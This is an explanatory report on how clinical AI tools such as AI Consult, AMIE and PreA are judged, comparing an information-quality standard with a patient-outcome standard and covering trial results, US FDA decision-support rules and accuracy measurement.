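# Judging clinical AI tools: patient experience and outcomes, or the quality of information given to the care team

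## What these tools do and the two ways of judging them

Some medical AI software takes a patient's history, rates how urgent a complaint is, or suggests diagnoses and tests. A doctor, nurse or other clinician then makes any diagnosis and decides on treatment. The newest tools run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text and able to hold a conversation and summarise it.

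Because the software affects patients through a clinician's decisions, people disagree about what would show that it works. Some think it is fair to judge only the information it supplies, while others would judge it by whether patients end up healthier or better cared for. A developer can often check accuracy against stored records, but showing an effect on health may take a trial with thousands of patients.

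### Three kinds of tool

Diagnostic decision support gives clinicians suggestions about a particular patient's diagnosis, tests or treatment and leaves the decision to them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested one such tool, AI Consult, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide the care there. As an officer types notes into the electronic record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks them and returns comments with a signal that is green for no issue, yellow for a minor issue or red for a critical concern. The officer does not have to ask for the advice and can ignore it. Patients never see the screen.

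A questioning assistant takes the patient's history before or during a visit and passes a summary to the care team. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested one such assistant, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), at a primary care practice in Boston. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted by text with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the main complaint, chose its next questions based on the diagnoses still possible and the gaps in the history, and let the patient correct its summary. It then listed possible diagnoses to raise at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also drafted a plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers kept for scoring and did not show to the patient or clinician.

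A triage assistant advises how soon a patient needs to be seen and by whom. According to *Shaping the Future of Men's Health*, it assigns a triage category based on the patient's history, symptoms and vital signs, such as pulse and temperature. In an emergency department, a triage nurse may act on the advice. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems* (Siira, Johansson and Nygren, 2025) describes one study in which triage nurses at first doubted that the software understood enough about culture and context, but later found that it helped them give safe care. In general practice, the software may instead sort requests before any clinician has looked at them. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports that Rwanda's babyl service carried out nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023. In England, patients submitted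 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, and the systems that receive these requests increasingly use AI to route them.

Real products can fall into more than one of these categories. AMIE both takes a history and lists diagnoses. So does PreA, a chatbot that Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested at two hospitals in western China in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. PreA's report to the specialist also proposes tests. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* points out that a trial of PreA therefore tests all these functions together, so nobody can credit its results to the questioning alone.

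### From the tool's output to the patient

The main path has four stages: information, the clinician's judgement, the care given, and the patient's health. Suppose a patient tells a questioning assistant that one calf has been swollen since a long flight. The assistant's summary lists a blood clot among the possible causes. The doctor, who might otherwise have assumed a muscle strain, orders an ultrasound scan, which finds a clot. The doctor prescribes a blood thinner, and the clot never reaches the lungs.

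The accurate summary does the patient no good if any one of these steps fails. The doctor may not have opened it, or would have asked about the flight anyway, the clinic may have no scanner, or the patient may stop taking the tablets. Errors in the summary reach the patient through the same steps, so an alert doctor can stop them. Doctors may also read the summary very quickly. In the PreA trial, specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each of the chatbot's reports before seeing the patient.

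A tool that talks to patients can also directly affect their experience of care. Patients who had just finished talking with AMIE reported high satisfaction before they had seen the clinician they came for. Their ratings don't reflect the software alone, since a supervising physician had watched the chat and discussed it with them before they filled in the survey. The peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), emphasized relationships rather than recovery in its headline.

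A tool can also change patients' experience indirectly, by affecting their visit with the doctor. Patients who used PreA by themselves rated ease of communication during the specialist visit at 3.99 on a five-point scale, against 3.44 for those who did not use it, and they found the doctor more attentive. The patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their answers. AI Consult can affect patients' experience only indirectly, and median satisfaction in the Kenyan trial was the same with and without the tool.

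### Fryback and Thornbury's six levels

Medicine faced a version of this problem decades ago with scanners, because a better picture of the body does not itself cure anyone. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, proposed judging whether imaging is worth having at six levels, from the quality of the image to costs and benefits for society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, adapted these levels to AI software. The table sets their typical measures for each level beside what that level could mean for a questioning or triage assistant.

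| Level | Typical measures for imaging software | Equivalent for a questioning or triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Reproducibility, error rate | The same answers from a patient produce the same summary |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity | The urgency rating or list of diagnoses fits the patient's true condition |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Radiologists' performance with and without the software | The clinician considers a diagnosis that would not have come to mind |
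| 4. Management | Effect on treatment or follow-up examinations | The clinician orders a different test or sees the patient sooner |
| 5. Patient outcome | Quality of life, illness, survival | The patient recovers faster or stays out of hospital |
| 6. Society | Costs, cost per year of life in good health | The benefit justifies what the health system pays |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag.

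Fryback and Thornbury's central claim is that success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. It is necessary on the main path because a scan that doesn't change the doctor's thinking gives no reason to change the plan, and an unchanged plan cannot improve the patient's health. People tend to overlook that it is not sufficient. A scan can be highly accurate without changing anyone's thinking, and it can change the diagnosis without changing the treatment, perhaps because both diagnoses call for the same drug.

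The ladder was designed for appraising scans, though, whereas patients converse with PreA directly. Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference between the notes specialists wrote with and without PreA, whether on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, yet patients reported a better visit with it. So experience can apparently improve without a detectable change at levels 3 and 4, and the claim of necessity holds when a tool affects patients through the clinician's judgement, but not when it affects them directly.

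The levels also do not have to be studied in order. Agweyu and colleagues measured several in a single trial, including the appropriateness of the diagnoses in the notes, patients' health, and the cost of running the model, which was about four US cents per patient. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level for whether a system works in the particular hospital where it would be used, since results from elsewhere may not apply there.

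Most published research addresses the lower levels. Antonissen and colleagues examined 421 papers for their 2023 update on commercial radiology products. Of these, 57% measured diagnostic accuracy and about 24% addressed any of levels 3 to 6, about the same share as in 2020. Their search ended in March 2023, so it missed some large breast-screening trials. For triage in general practice, evidence is missing from a lower level upward. None of the 22 studies of AI-supported triage tallied in *AI Triage in Primary Care* evaluated a tool in primary care with data from real patients.

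### Donabedian's structure, process and outcome

*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) describes an older scheme for assessing doctors and hospitals, which distinguishes structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including buildings, equipment and staff qualifications. Process is what clinicians do, for instance whether they took a complete history and could justify the treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient, in terms of recovery, restored function and survival.

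Donabedian discussed outcomes first and described their drawbacks. Many factors other than care affect them, some outcomes take decades to appear, and a bad outcome does not show which part of the care was at fault. He still concluded that outcomes by and large remain the "ultimate validators" of medical care. He called process measures "less stable and less final", but more directly relevant to whether clinicians practised medicine properly.

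The two schemes fit together fairly well. Software is equipment, so levels 1 and 2 mostly describe structure. Levels 3 and 4 describe process, and level 5 describes outcome. A questioning assistant fits less neatly, because Donabedian counted the completeness of the history as process, and the assistant collects part of that history. Patient experience is also hard to place. *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* presents a version of the scheme that counts communication between patient and clinician as process and satisfaction as outcome, but one questionnaire often covers both.

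### The information standard and the outcome standard

Under the information standard, a tool should be judged only by the quality of what it tells the care team, which is tested at levels 1 and 2. Evaluators compare the tool's answers with a reference standard, the best available account of the patient's condition, to check whether the history is complete, the urgency rating is right and the suggested diagnoses include the true one. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a study at an emergency department in Riyadh, physicians triaged patients as usual and a research assistant entered the same details into ChatGPT. When ChatGPT and the physician disagreed, a consultant who had seen neither answer decided which was right. ChatGPT's answers played no part in the usual triage, so the study could not have found an effect on health. On this view, clinicians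 are responsible for whatever happens from level 3 upwards because they make the decision. Regulation of laboratory tests is partly similar. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that trials for US clearance commonly concentrate on levels 1 and 2, though the insurers who decide whether to pay may want more.

The outcome standard judges a tool by its effect on patients' health and experience. It corresponds to level 5 of the six levels, plus patient experience, which has no level of its own. Under this standard, accuracy and changes in the clinician's thinking and plans are means to better health and experience. Changes in thinking and plans can help explain why health did or did not improve, or serve as a surrogate, a measure that researchers expect to predict the health result. Neither standard settles the question of cost, which is level 6. For AI Consult, the relevant measure under the outcome standard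 is the main one in the Kenyan trial, treatment failure within 14 days. This covered patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

### Reading a trial

Patients whose clinician uses a new tool may do better than others for unrelated reasons, such as being younger, less ill or at a better clinic. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning the tool by chance. With enough people, the groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so the tool is the most likely explanation for any difference too large to be due to chance. The PreA trial randomly assigned each patient to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it.

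Randomising individual patients would not have worked for AI Consult, because an officer who had read its advice in the morning could hardly forget it for the afternoon's patients. Agweyu and colleagues therefore ran a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups at random. They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it, and each patient belonged to the group of the officer who saw them. This design needs more patients, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and so each extra one adds less information. The researchers planned for one and a half times as many patients as individual randomisation would have needed.

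They reported the result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. With AI Consult, 102 patients had a treatment failure and 4,591 did not. Without it, 94 did and 4,560 did not. Dividing the first odds by the second gives about 1.08. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so on the raw counts treatment failure was very slightly more common with the tool.

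The published figure, however, is 0.77, which points in the opposite direction from the raw ratio. The researchers had adjusted for differences between officers and clinics. Clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, so the raw ratio partly reflects differences between clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585.

The 95% confidence interval around the 0.77 estimate runs from 0.55 to 1.08. This is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is not statistically significant. The trial did not establish whether AI Consult prevents treatment failures or makes no difference. In absolute terms, the interval runs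 from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

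## The claim that the tool only assists and the care team decides

Much of the appeal of the information standard comes from the familiar description of these tools as aids to clinicians, who make the decisions. Developers, hospitals, doctors' organisations and regulators all use some version of this description. In the United States, it affects whether a developer has to show a regulator any evidence before selling a product.

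### Aid and replacement

Developers can say that a tool only assists the care team to reassure doctors that they keep their authority. Google DeepMind's label "AI co-clinician" goes slightly beyond that description. According to Dose of AI's *The Proof Problem*, "co-clinician" implies more clinical agency than regulators, liability rules and patients are ready for.

A tool described as an aid is easy for hospitals to adopt. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a report on a summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) note that decision support built into electronic records is widely available, partly because some of it falls outside federal oversight and seems cheap to switch on. Doctors' groups also describe these tools as aids, to defend clinical judgement, although this description leaves doctors with the blame. The American Medical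 Association and the Digital Medicine Society write in the *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report* that physicians "remain responsible for decisions influenced by AI", even though they cannot always see a system's limitations or how it fails.

The claim implies that patients have a safeguard, because a clinician can examine them, knows things that nobody typed into the software, and can overrule a bad suggestion. Some evidence supports this arrangement. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, summarised a review of influential 2025 studies by ARISE, a research network at Stanford and Harvard, which found the most consistent benefits when AI supported clinicians rather than replacing them. But much of that evidence comes from measuring how clinicians performed with the software, which goes beyond what the information standard requires.

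Autonomous software runs without a clinician who could catch an error. For example, some programs screen for diabetic eye disease on their own, so their output is effectively the decision. Angus and colleagues mention the idea that US states could one day license AI agents as "digital physicians".

Triage in general practice can fall between assisting and deciding. If software sorts patients' requests before any clinician has read them, a doctor still decides how to treat each patient, but the software has already affected who waits. It can put a seriously ill patient at the bottom of the queue without any clinician having judged that the wait is safe.

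### The US exemption for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that its developer intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers software whose intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

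1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
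4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

A developer whose product qualifies can sell it without first showing the FDA that it is accurate, let alone that it improves anyone's health. The government can bring a product back under regulation if it finds the product reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

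The fourth criterion writes into law the idea that the software only assists the clinician. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers tell clinicians whom the product is for, what information it needs, how it was built and tested, and what data it relies on. The software should also point out relevant missing information for each patient, such as a test result. The guidance is not binding, and developers may make independent review possible in other ways.

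In two of the FDA's examples, a program's exemption depends on whether it explains its ranking to the doctor. One program ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. It is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but provides neither, so the FDA counts it as a device, regardless of which program's ranking is more accurate.

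It is less clear how a large language model would fare. The FDA accepts that a recommendation may come from AI, and a developer can describe the training data and the results of validation studies. A doctor can learn from these how well the tool performs in general, but may not learn why it suggested a particular diagnosis for a particular patient. Angus and colleagues point out that the mathematics of such models is so complex that describing it may reveal little about how they will perform clinically.

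The criterion also concerns what the developer intends and makes possible. The FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests, but the statute does not require proof that clinicians check the advice. They may not check it even when they are not handling emergencies, as in the PreA trial, where the specialists only glanced at the reports.

#### What changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. The statute stayed the same. The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. According to the law firm King & Spalding in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, a program failed the third criterion under the 2022 guidance if it gave a risk score for a disease, made a time-critical recommendation, or offered one option where it could have offered several. The firm argued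 that these limits went beyond the statute, which refers to supporting professionals or providing recommendations.

Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment still fails that criterion. But the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Such a program is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse its enforcement policy without Congress.

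In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency no longer considers urgency when deciding whether software provides a recommendation, but does consider it when deciding whether the clinician can review that recommendation independently. The agency reasons that people in a hurry are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. So a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can benefit from the new policy, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

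Lawyers have mostly played down the revision. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington did not consider it a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental. Handler saw a loosening of oversight that shifts more responsibility to developers and health systems. Both descriptions seem fair, since the four criteria are unchanged but a tool that names one diagnosis now has an easier route to clinicians. A single diagnosis also gives clinicians less to compare than a list would.

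#### How the three kinds of tool fare

Diagnostic decision support for clinicians fits the exemption best, provided that it explains its recommendations and the decision is not urgent. An assistant that questions patients is harder to classify because it gives information to both patients and professionals. The FDA's examples of exempt functions include summaries of patient data for a professional, but software that makes recommendations to patients is a device. If a US product listed possible diagnoses for patients to raise at their visit, as AMIE did, that function would probably not be exempt, although under other policies the FDA might not enforce its requirements if the risk were low.

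Emergency triage assistants generally count as devices too. One FDA example is software that uses a radiologist's findings and other information to advise whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre. The doctor makes the final decision, but the software is still a device because the decision is urgent and the output is specific. By contrast, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that recommends either conservative care or a surgical referral for chronic back pain.

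Even when the FDA reviews a product, clearance does not necessarily require evidence of better clinical outcomes, as Angus and colleagues note. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reported that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three using outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. In practice, US regulation is often closer to the information standard, and the FDA does not check even the quality of information from exempt software.

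That could change for generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use it (FDA, 2026). AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a possible approach that starts with benchmark tests, followed by clinical confirmation. The agency would also consider how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported that idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). But the FDA's paper proposes no change of policy, and MedTech Dive reported afterwards that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

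### The argument for the information standard

The case for judging a tool only by its information rests on five premises:

1. The tool controls only its output. A questioning assistant can write a summary, but it cannot order a scan.
2. Clinicians control the rest, within the limits of what their clinic can provide and what patients agree to.
3. A tool should answer only for what it controls.
4. Medicine often accepts laboratory tests because they are accurate, without a trial showing that each one improves health.
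5. Outcome trials take longer than a model version lasts.

The argument depends mostly on its premises about control. If they hold, it is unfair to judge the tool by anything beyond its output. Suppose two clinics install the same triage assistant, and at each it correctly flags a patient who needs to be seen today. Only one clinic has a free appointment. That clinic's patient does better, but it would be odd to rate the software differently at the two clinics.

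The comparison with laboratory tests adds a precedent, and the point about trials adds a practical reason. If a hospital waits for outcome evidence, it may no longer be able to buy the product that was tested. The Kenyan trial, for example, used a model from 2024, and its results appeared in 2026. Handler also acknowledges that newer models have replaced many of those in the studies that ARISE reviewed.

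### The objections and how far they succeed

In April 2026 Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto asked in *Nature Medicine* whether AI is improving care outcomes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argued that researchers have not widely evaluated health care AI for clinical benefit. Much of the literature measures how algorithms perform on past records or in tightly controlled datasets, and research funding may reward novelty and good scores over studies of clinical impact. They called for more randomised trials and other prospective studies, and for monitoring after a tool goes into use. Wiens also co-wrote the JAMA Summit report, so the two works are not fully independent. The report explains in more detail why accuracy may not carry over into care.

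#### The output comes in a package

Angus and colleagues count the software, its interface and user training as a single intervention, because a poor interface or a lack of training could make an accurate tool much less effective. An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may also work differently in an emergency department than on a ward, or in a community hospital than in a teaching hospital. A test on stored records does not measure the effects of interface, training or setting.

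A defender of the information standard can accept part of the objection. The developer designs the screen and decides when an alert appears, but does not control staffing on the ward. Evaluators could therefore reasonably ask whether the information arrives in time and whether clinicians understand it. The defender would still judge the tool by the information it gives the care team, but could no longer use the convenient test of relying only on a score on old cases.

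#### Clinicians' decisions are not independent of the tool

The software's suggestion can change what the clinician notices, whereas the second premise treats the clinician as a separate cause who takes over once the software has finished. According to the FDA, automation bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Handler cites studies in which clinicians followed wrong recommendations even when they could have detected the error, and made worse decisions than they would have without AI. Clinicians sometimes miss bad advice, which is enough to weaken the premise. How often they catch it belongs to the next stage of the path.

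One reply is that clinicians are trained professionals who can disagree with the tool, and that wrong advice is a failure of information anyway. Measuring accuracy would count those errors, but it would not show how much damage they did. Two tools with the same error rate could have very different effects if one makes obvious mistakes and the other makes plausible ones. An accuracy score also would not show whether doctors had stopped looking for problems that the software did not mention.

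#### Accurate tools may change nothing

Fryback and Thornbury's warning about scans applies here too, since even a perfect answer may add nothing if the doctor had already reached it. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026) similarly writes in *AI in Healthcare* that benchmarks can filter out really bad approaches but cannot identify good ones.

Defenders can answer that the tool has worked if its second opinion is correct, even if nobody needed it, and that the clinic alone is at fault if it ignores good advice. This is a reasonable way to judge the software, but it is less helpful to a hospital deciding whether to pay for the tool, or to a doctor who has to read one more message for every patient.

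#### Medicine judges other things by effects their makers do not control

Drug trials usually count everyone assigned to the drug, including people who stop taking it, even though the drug company doesn't control whether patients take their tablets. They do this because a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know what happens to patients who are offered it. By the same reasoning, a trial of a clinical tool should include the doctors who ignore it.

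The comparison is imperfect because a drug acts on the body, whereas advice acts through a professional who has a duty to think about it. The professional therefore shares responsibility for the result. Researchers can still compare what happens to patients with and without the tool, and the professional's role is no reason to leave the result out.

#### Laboratory tests do a narrower job

Angus and colleagues distinguish technology that provides information from AI tools that also contribute to judgement under uncertainty. A potassium test measures one quantity, and doctors have long experience of what to do when it is too high. A list of possible diagnoses also contributes to judgement, since it influences which explanations the doctor takes seriously and perhaps in what order.

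The defence is stronger for some tools than for others. A questioning assistant that records when the pain began, what makes it worse and which medicines the patient takes is fairly close to a laboratory test, but less so if it adds a ranked list of diagnoses. The precedent is also weaker than it may seem, because software that analyses the signal from a laboratory test fails the first criterion of the US exemption and remains a device. The reputation of laboratory tests is therefore no reason to trust a tool whose accuracy has never been demonstrated.

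#### Trials need not all be slow

The practical premise is the hardest to dismiss, and Angus and colleagues largely accept it. They write that a tool might need several randomised trials to cover all its reasonable uses, and that relying on conventional trials by default "seems quite impractical". They also warn that evaluating a tool could cost more than developing it.

They do not conclude from this that accuracy is enough. Researchers can build a trial into the electronic record, so that routine care supplies the data, or introduce a tool to groups of clinicians in random order and compare results before and after each group starts. Other industries routinely run A/B tests, which randomly assign people to different versions of a product and compare the results, but health systems rarely do. Follow-up can also be short. The Kenyan trial followed patients for only two weeks, although it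 needed more than 9,000 of them.

Accuracy results can also go out of date, since a new model may make different mistakes. They are usually cheaper to renew, but the initial results can be slow to obtain. Angus and colleagues describe a study that had to enrol more than 400,000 people to determine whether a smartwatch tool could identify an irregular heart rhythm. A hospital can still learn something about a new model from a trial of an older one. For example, if doctors in the trial never opened the summaries, a more accurate model would not solve that problem.

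### Three questions that the description runs together

Suppose an AI tool that questions patients leaves one patient's blood thinner out of its summary. The doctor, who would normally have asked about medicines, trusts the summary and prescribes an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and the patient has a serious bleed. Saying that the tool only assists and the doctor decides answers at most one of three separate questions about what happened.

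**Who is responsible for the decision?** A court or licensing board might hold the doctor responsible, because the doctor signed the prescription and perhaps should have checked. But the law is not settled, and Angus and colleagues say there is little case law on whether liability falls on the professional, the health system or the developer. They add that once a tool's benefits are well established, a doctor could be liable for failing to use it. Many providers also reject the idea that making the decision means carrying all the risk. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups responded to the FDA's discussion paper by asking the agency to make technology companies responsible for their devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

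The tool contributed to the bleed, because without the summary the doctor would have asked. That remains true even if the doctor deserves all the blame. The tool's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and that includes how the doctor reacted. Likewise, if a summary reminds a doctor to order the right scan, the tool helped, even though the doctor deserves credit for ordering it.

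**What does a buyer or regulator need to know?** A hospital deciding whether to keep the assistant needs to know how often such omissions harm patients, and how often the assistant reveals a medicine that a rushed doctor would have missed. One bleed cannot establish either frequency, and both must reflect the time and habits of the hospital's own doctors. A regulator must decide whether the product is acceptable across many hospitals and what warnings or limits it needs. Establishing who would be to blame does not settle either decision.

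The argument from control is strongest on responsibility, because a developer should not be held responsible for a clinic's lack of appointments. But it gives no reason to think that the tool has no effects beyond its output, or that a buyer can safely ignore them. Accuracy may still be enough evidence when people already know how clinicians will use the information and that using it helps patients. This possibility is also relevant to European and British evidence rules.

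It is also unclear who should evaluate these tools. Angus and colleagues observe that developers tend to test what they claim, which may be accuracy or revenue, while many health systems lack the money or expertise for a thorough evaluation. They quote Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who did not believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm once it was in clinical use. ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) cites a 2025 study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, in which about 65% of US hospitals had adopted AI-assisted predictive tools but only two-thirds of those had assessed the tools' accuracy. In its recommendations to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (2025) asked for standards that would have vendors and developers evaluate their devices after hospitals start using them, with requirements that depend on the risk.

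## How the quality of the information is measured

Evaluators can measure the quality of the information a tool gives the care team in several ways. For the patient with the swollen calf, they could check whether the scan found the clot that the assistant had suggested, and where the clot ranked in its list. They could measure how much of the relevant history, such as the long flight, the summary included. They could look for danger signs that the assistant didn't ask about, such as breathlessness, which may mean that a clot has reached the lungs. Or they could ask experienced doctors to rate the summary.

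The same summary can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. An assistant could list the clot first without ever asking about breathing, or ask every relevant question and still list the wrong diagnoses.

### Agreement with a reference standard

Written cases make it easiest to check a tool's answer against a reference standard, because the writer already knows the diagnosis. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of experts working through a case step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), MAI-DxO also chose tests with lower estimated costs. The comparison took place in a controlled simulation.

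Written cases leave out much of what an assistant has to do when it questions a patient. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that the clinician who prepared the case has already worked out which details matter. They cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. They also describe an AI agent that outperformed physicians on a subset of more than 500 emergency cases, but the patients' histories came from discharge summaries, so clinicians had already taken and organized them. The article is an opinion piece and several of its authors work at a company, Atman Labs, but the original studies acknowledge many of the limitations it lists.

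Results from real patients can still mislead if evaluators leave out the difficult cases. In another study that Sivanathan and colleagues discuss, an autonomous primary care system agreed with the clinician's diagnosis in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters where its confidence passed a threshold, but in only 87.0% of those where it did not. Leaving out uncertain cases is reasonable if the software will also refer them to a clinician in practice, but a clinic then needs to know how many of its patients would be referred.

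An agreement rate also weights every correct answer equally. Recognising an obvious cold counts as much as spotting a disease the doctor would have missed.

### The rank of the true diagnosis in a list

Many tools suggest several diagnoses, so evaluators commonly report how often the correct one comes first, in the top three, or anywhere in the list. The choice of measure makes a large difference in the AMIE clinic study, which ran at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025 with funding from Google's parent company. Every patient used the tool, so there was no comparison group. A hundred patients completed the chat, and the researchers analysed the 98 who also attended their appointment.

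AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The final diagnosis was in the top three in 75% of cases and first in 56%. Campbell (2026), in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, reported that the AI got the diagnosis right 90% of the time. Most readers would take that figure to refer to AMIE's first suggestion rather than the whole list.

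Two physicians scored each list of diagnoses on a five-point scale. Brodeur and colleagues counted a list as correct if it received the top score, for including the actual diagnosis, or the score below it, for including something "very close, but not exact". Accepting a close diagnosis is more sensible when the two conditions need the same care.

AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were generally longer than the clinicians' own. Longer lists score better, but they give the doctor more to rule out. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the doctors would have thought of the same diagnoses without AMIE. The 90% figure covers two versions of the system because the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 encounters.

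A further analysis tracked how AMIE's working list changed during each chat. In chats that ended with a correct list, the list was already much more accurate after the first exchange than in the other chats. Further questions improved the list only in these chats. AMIE's confidence rose over time in both groups and was unrelated to whether it was right. The accuracy of the final list therefore depended partly on what the patient said at the start, and a doctor could not have used AMIE's confidence to decide which lists to trust.

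### A reference standard that the tool may have influenced

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists established the final diagnosis from the patient's record, including any later test results and specialists' notes, without seeing AMIE's output. A diagnostic test supported the diagnosis for 46 patients. The other 52 diagnoses were presumptive, made by a clinician without a confirming test. This is normal in urgent care, where many complaints clear up on their own. But the researchers had sent AMIE's list to the clinicians before the visit, so it could have influenced those diagnoses.

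Suppose AMIE lists acid reflux as a possible cause of a lingering cough. The doctor reads the list, finds reflux plausible, records it and suggests an antacid. The cough fades, as it might have done anyway. Eight weeks later the internists find reflux in the record, so AMIE's suggestion counts as correct. Hiding AMIE's output from the internists does not prevent this, because AMIE may already have influenced the record. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call a similar problem incorporation bias, in which the result of the test under study becomes part of the reference standard.

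Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for presumptive diagnoses, although the difference was not statistically significant. This could be because AMIE's list influenced the clinicians, or because conditions diagnosed without testing tend to be common and easy to recognise. Some clinicians had not read the list, so it cannot have influenced them.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 patients. Even if those 88 included all 52 patients with presumptive diagnoses, they must also have included at least 36 of the 46 whose diagnosis a test supported, which is 78%. The list would therefore still look fairly good if evaluators ignored every presumptive case. The same calculation gives almost no assurance about the 56% figure for first place, because nearly all of those 55 hits could have been presumptive.

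Tests also miss some diseases, because doctors mostly order them for conditions they have already thought of. A disease that neither AMIE nor the doctor considered may never appear in the record.

Researchers could avoid much of the trouble by having doctors write down their own diagnosis before they open the tool's list, or by having a second clinician, who never sees the list, examine the patient. The first option would take a few minutes per patient and would change the visit, because the doctor would no longer have the summary at the start.

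### Completeness of the history

An assistant that questions patients mainly produces a history, so diagnostic accuracy measures its work only indirectly. Evaluators can assess the history more directly by checking whether the transcript covers the topics that a good interview would. In the AMIE study, three physicians rated each of the 98 conversations. They marked the past medical history as inadequate in two, the family history in four and the medication history in one.

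They also decided that leaving out family history was acceptable in 43 cases. What counts as complete therefore depends on the complaint, and a checklist that rewarded every question would favour long interviews. The physicians who supervised the chats had noticed that older patients often needed a long time, partly because they typed slowly and took many medicines.

A transcript shows that AMIE asked about medicines, but finding out whether the patient forgot one requires a second source, such as pharmacy records or another interview. AMIE could not look at the patient's health record, so it could not detect such an omission itself.

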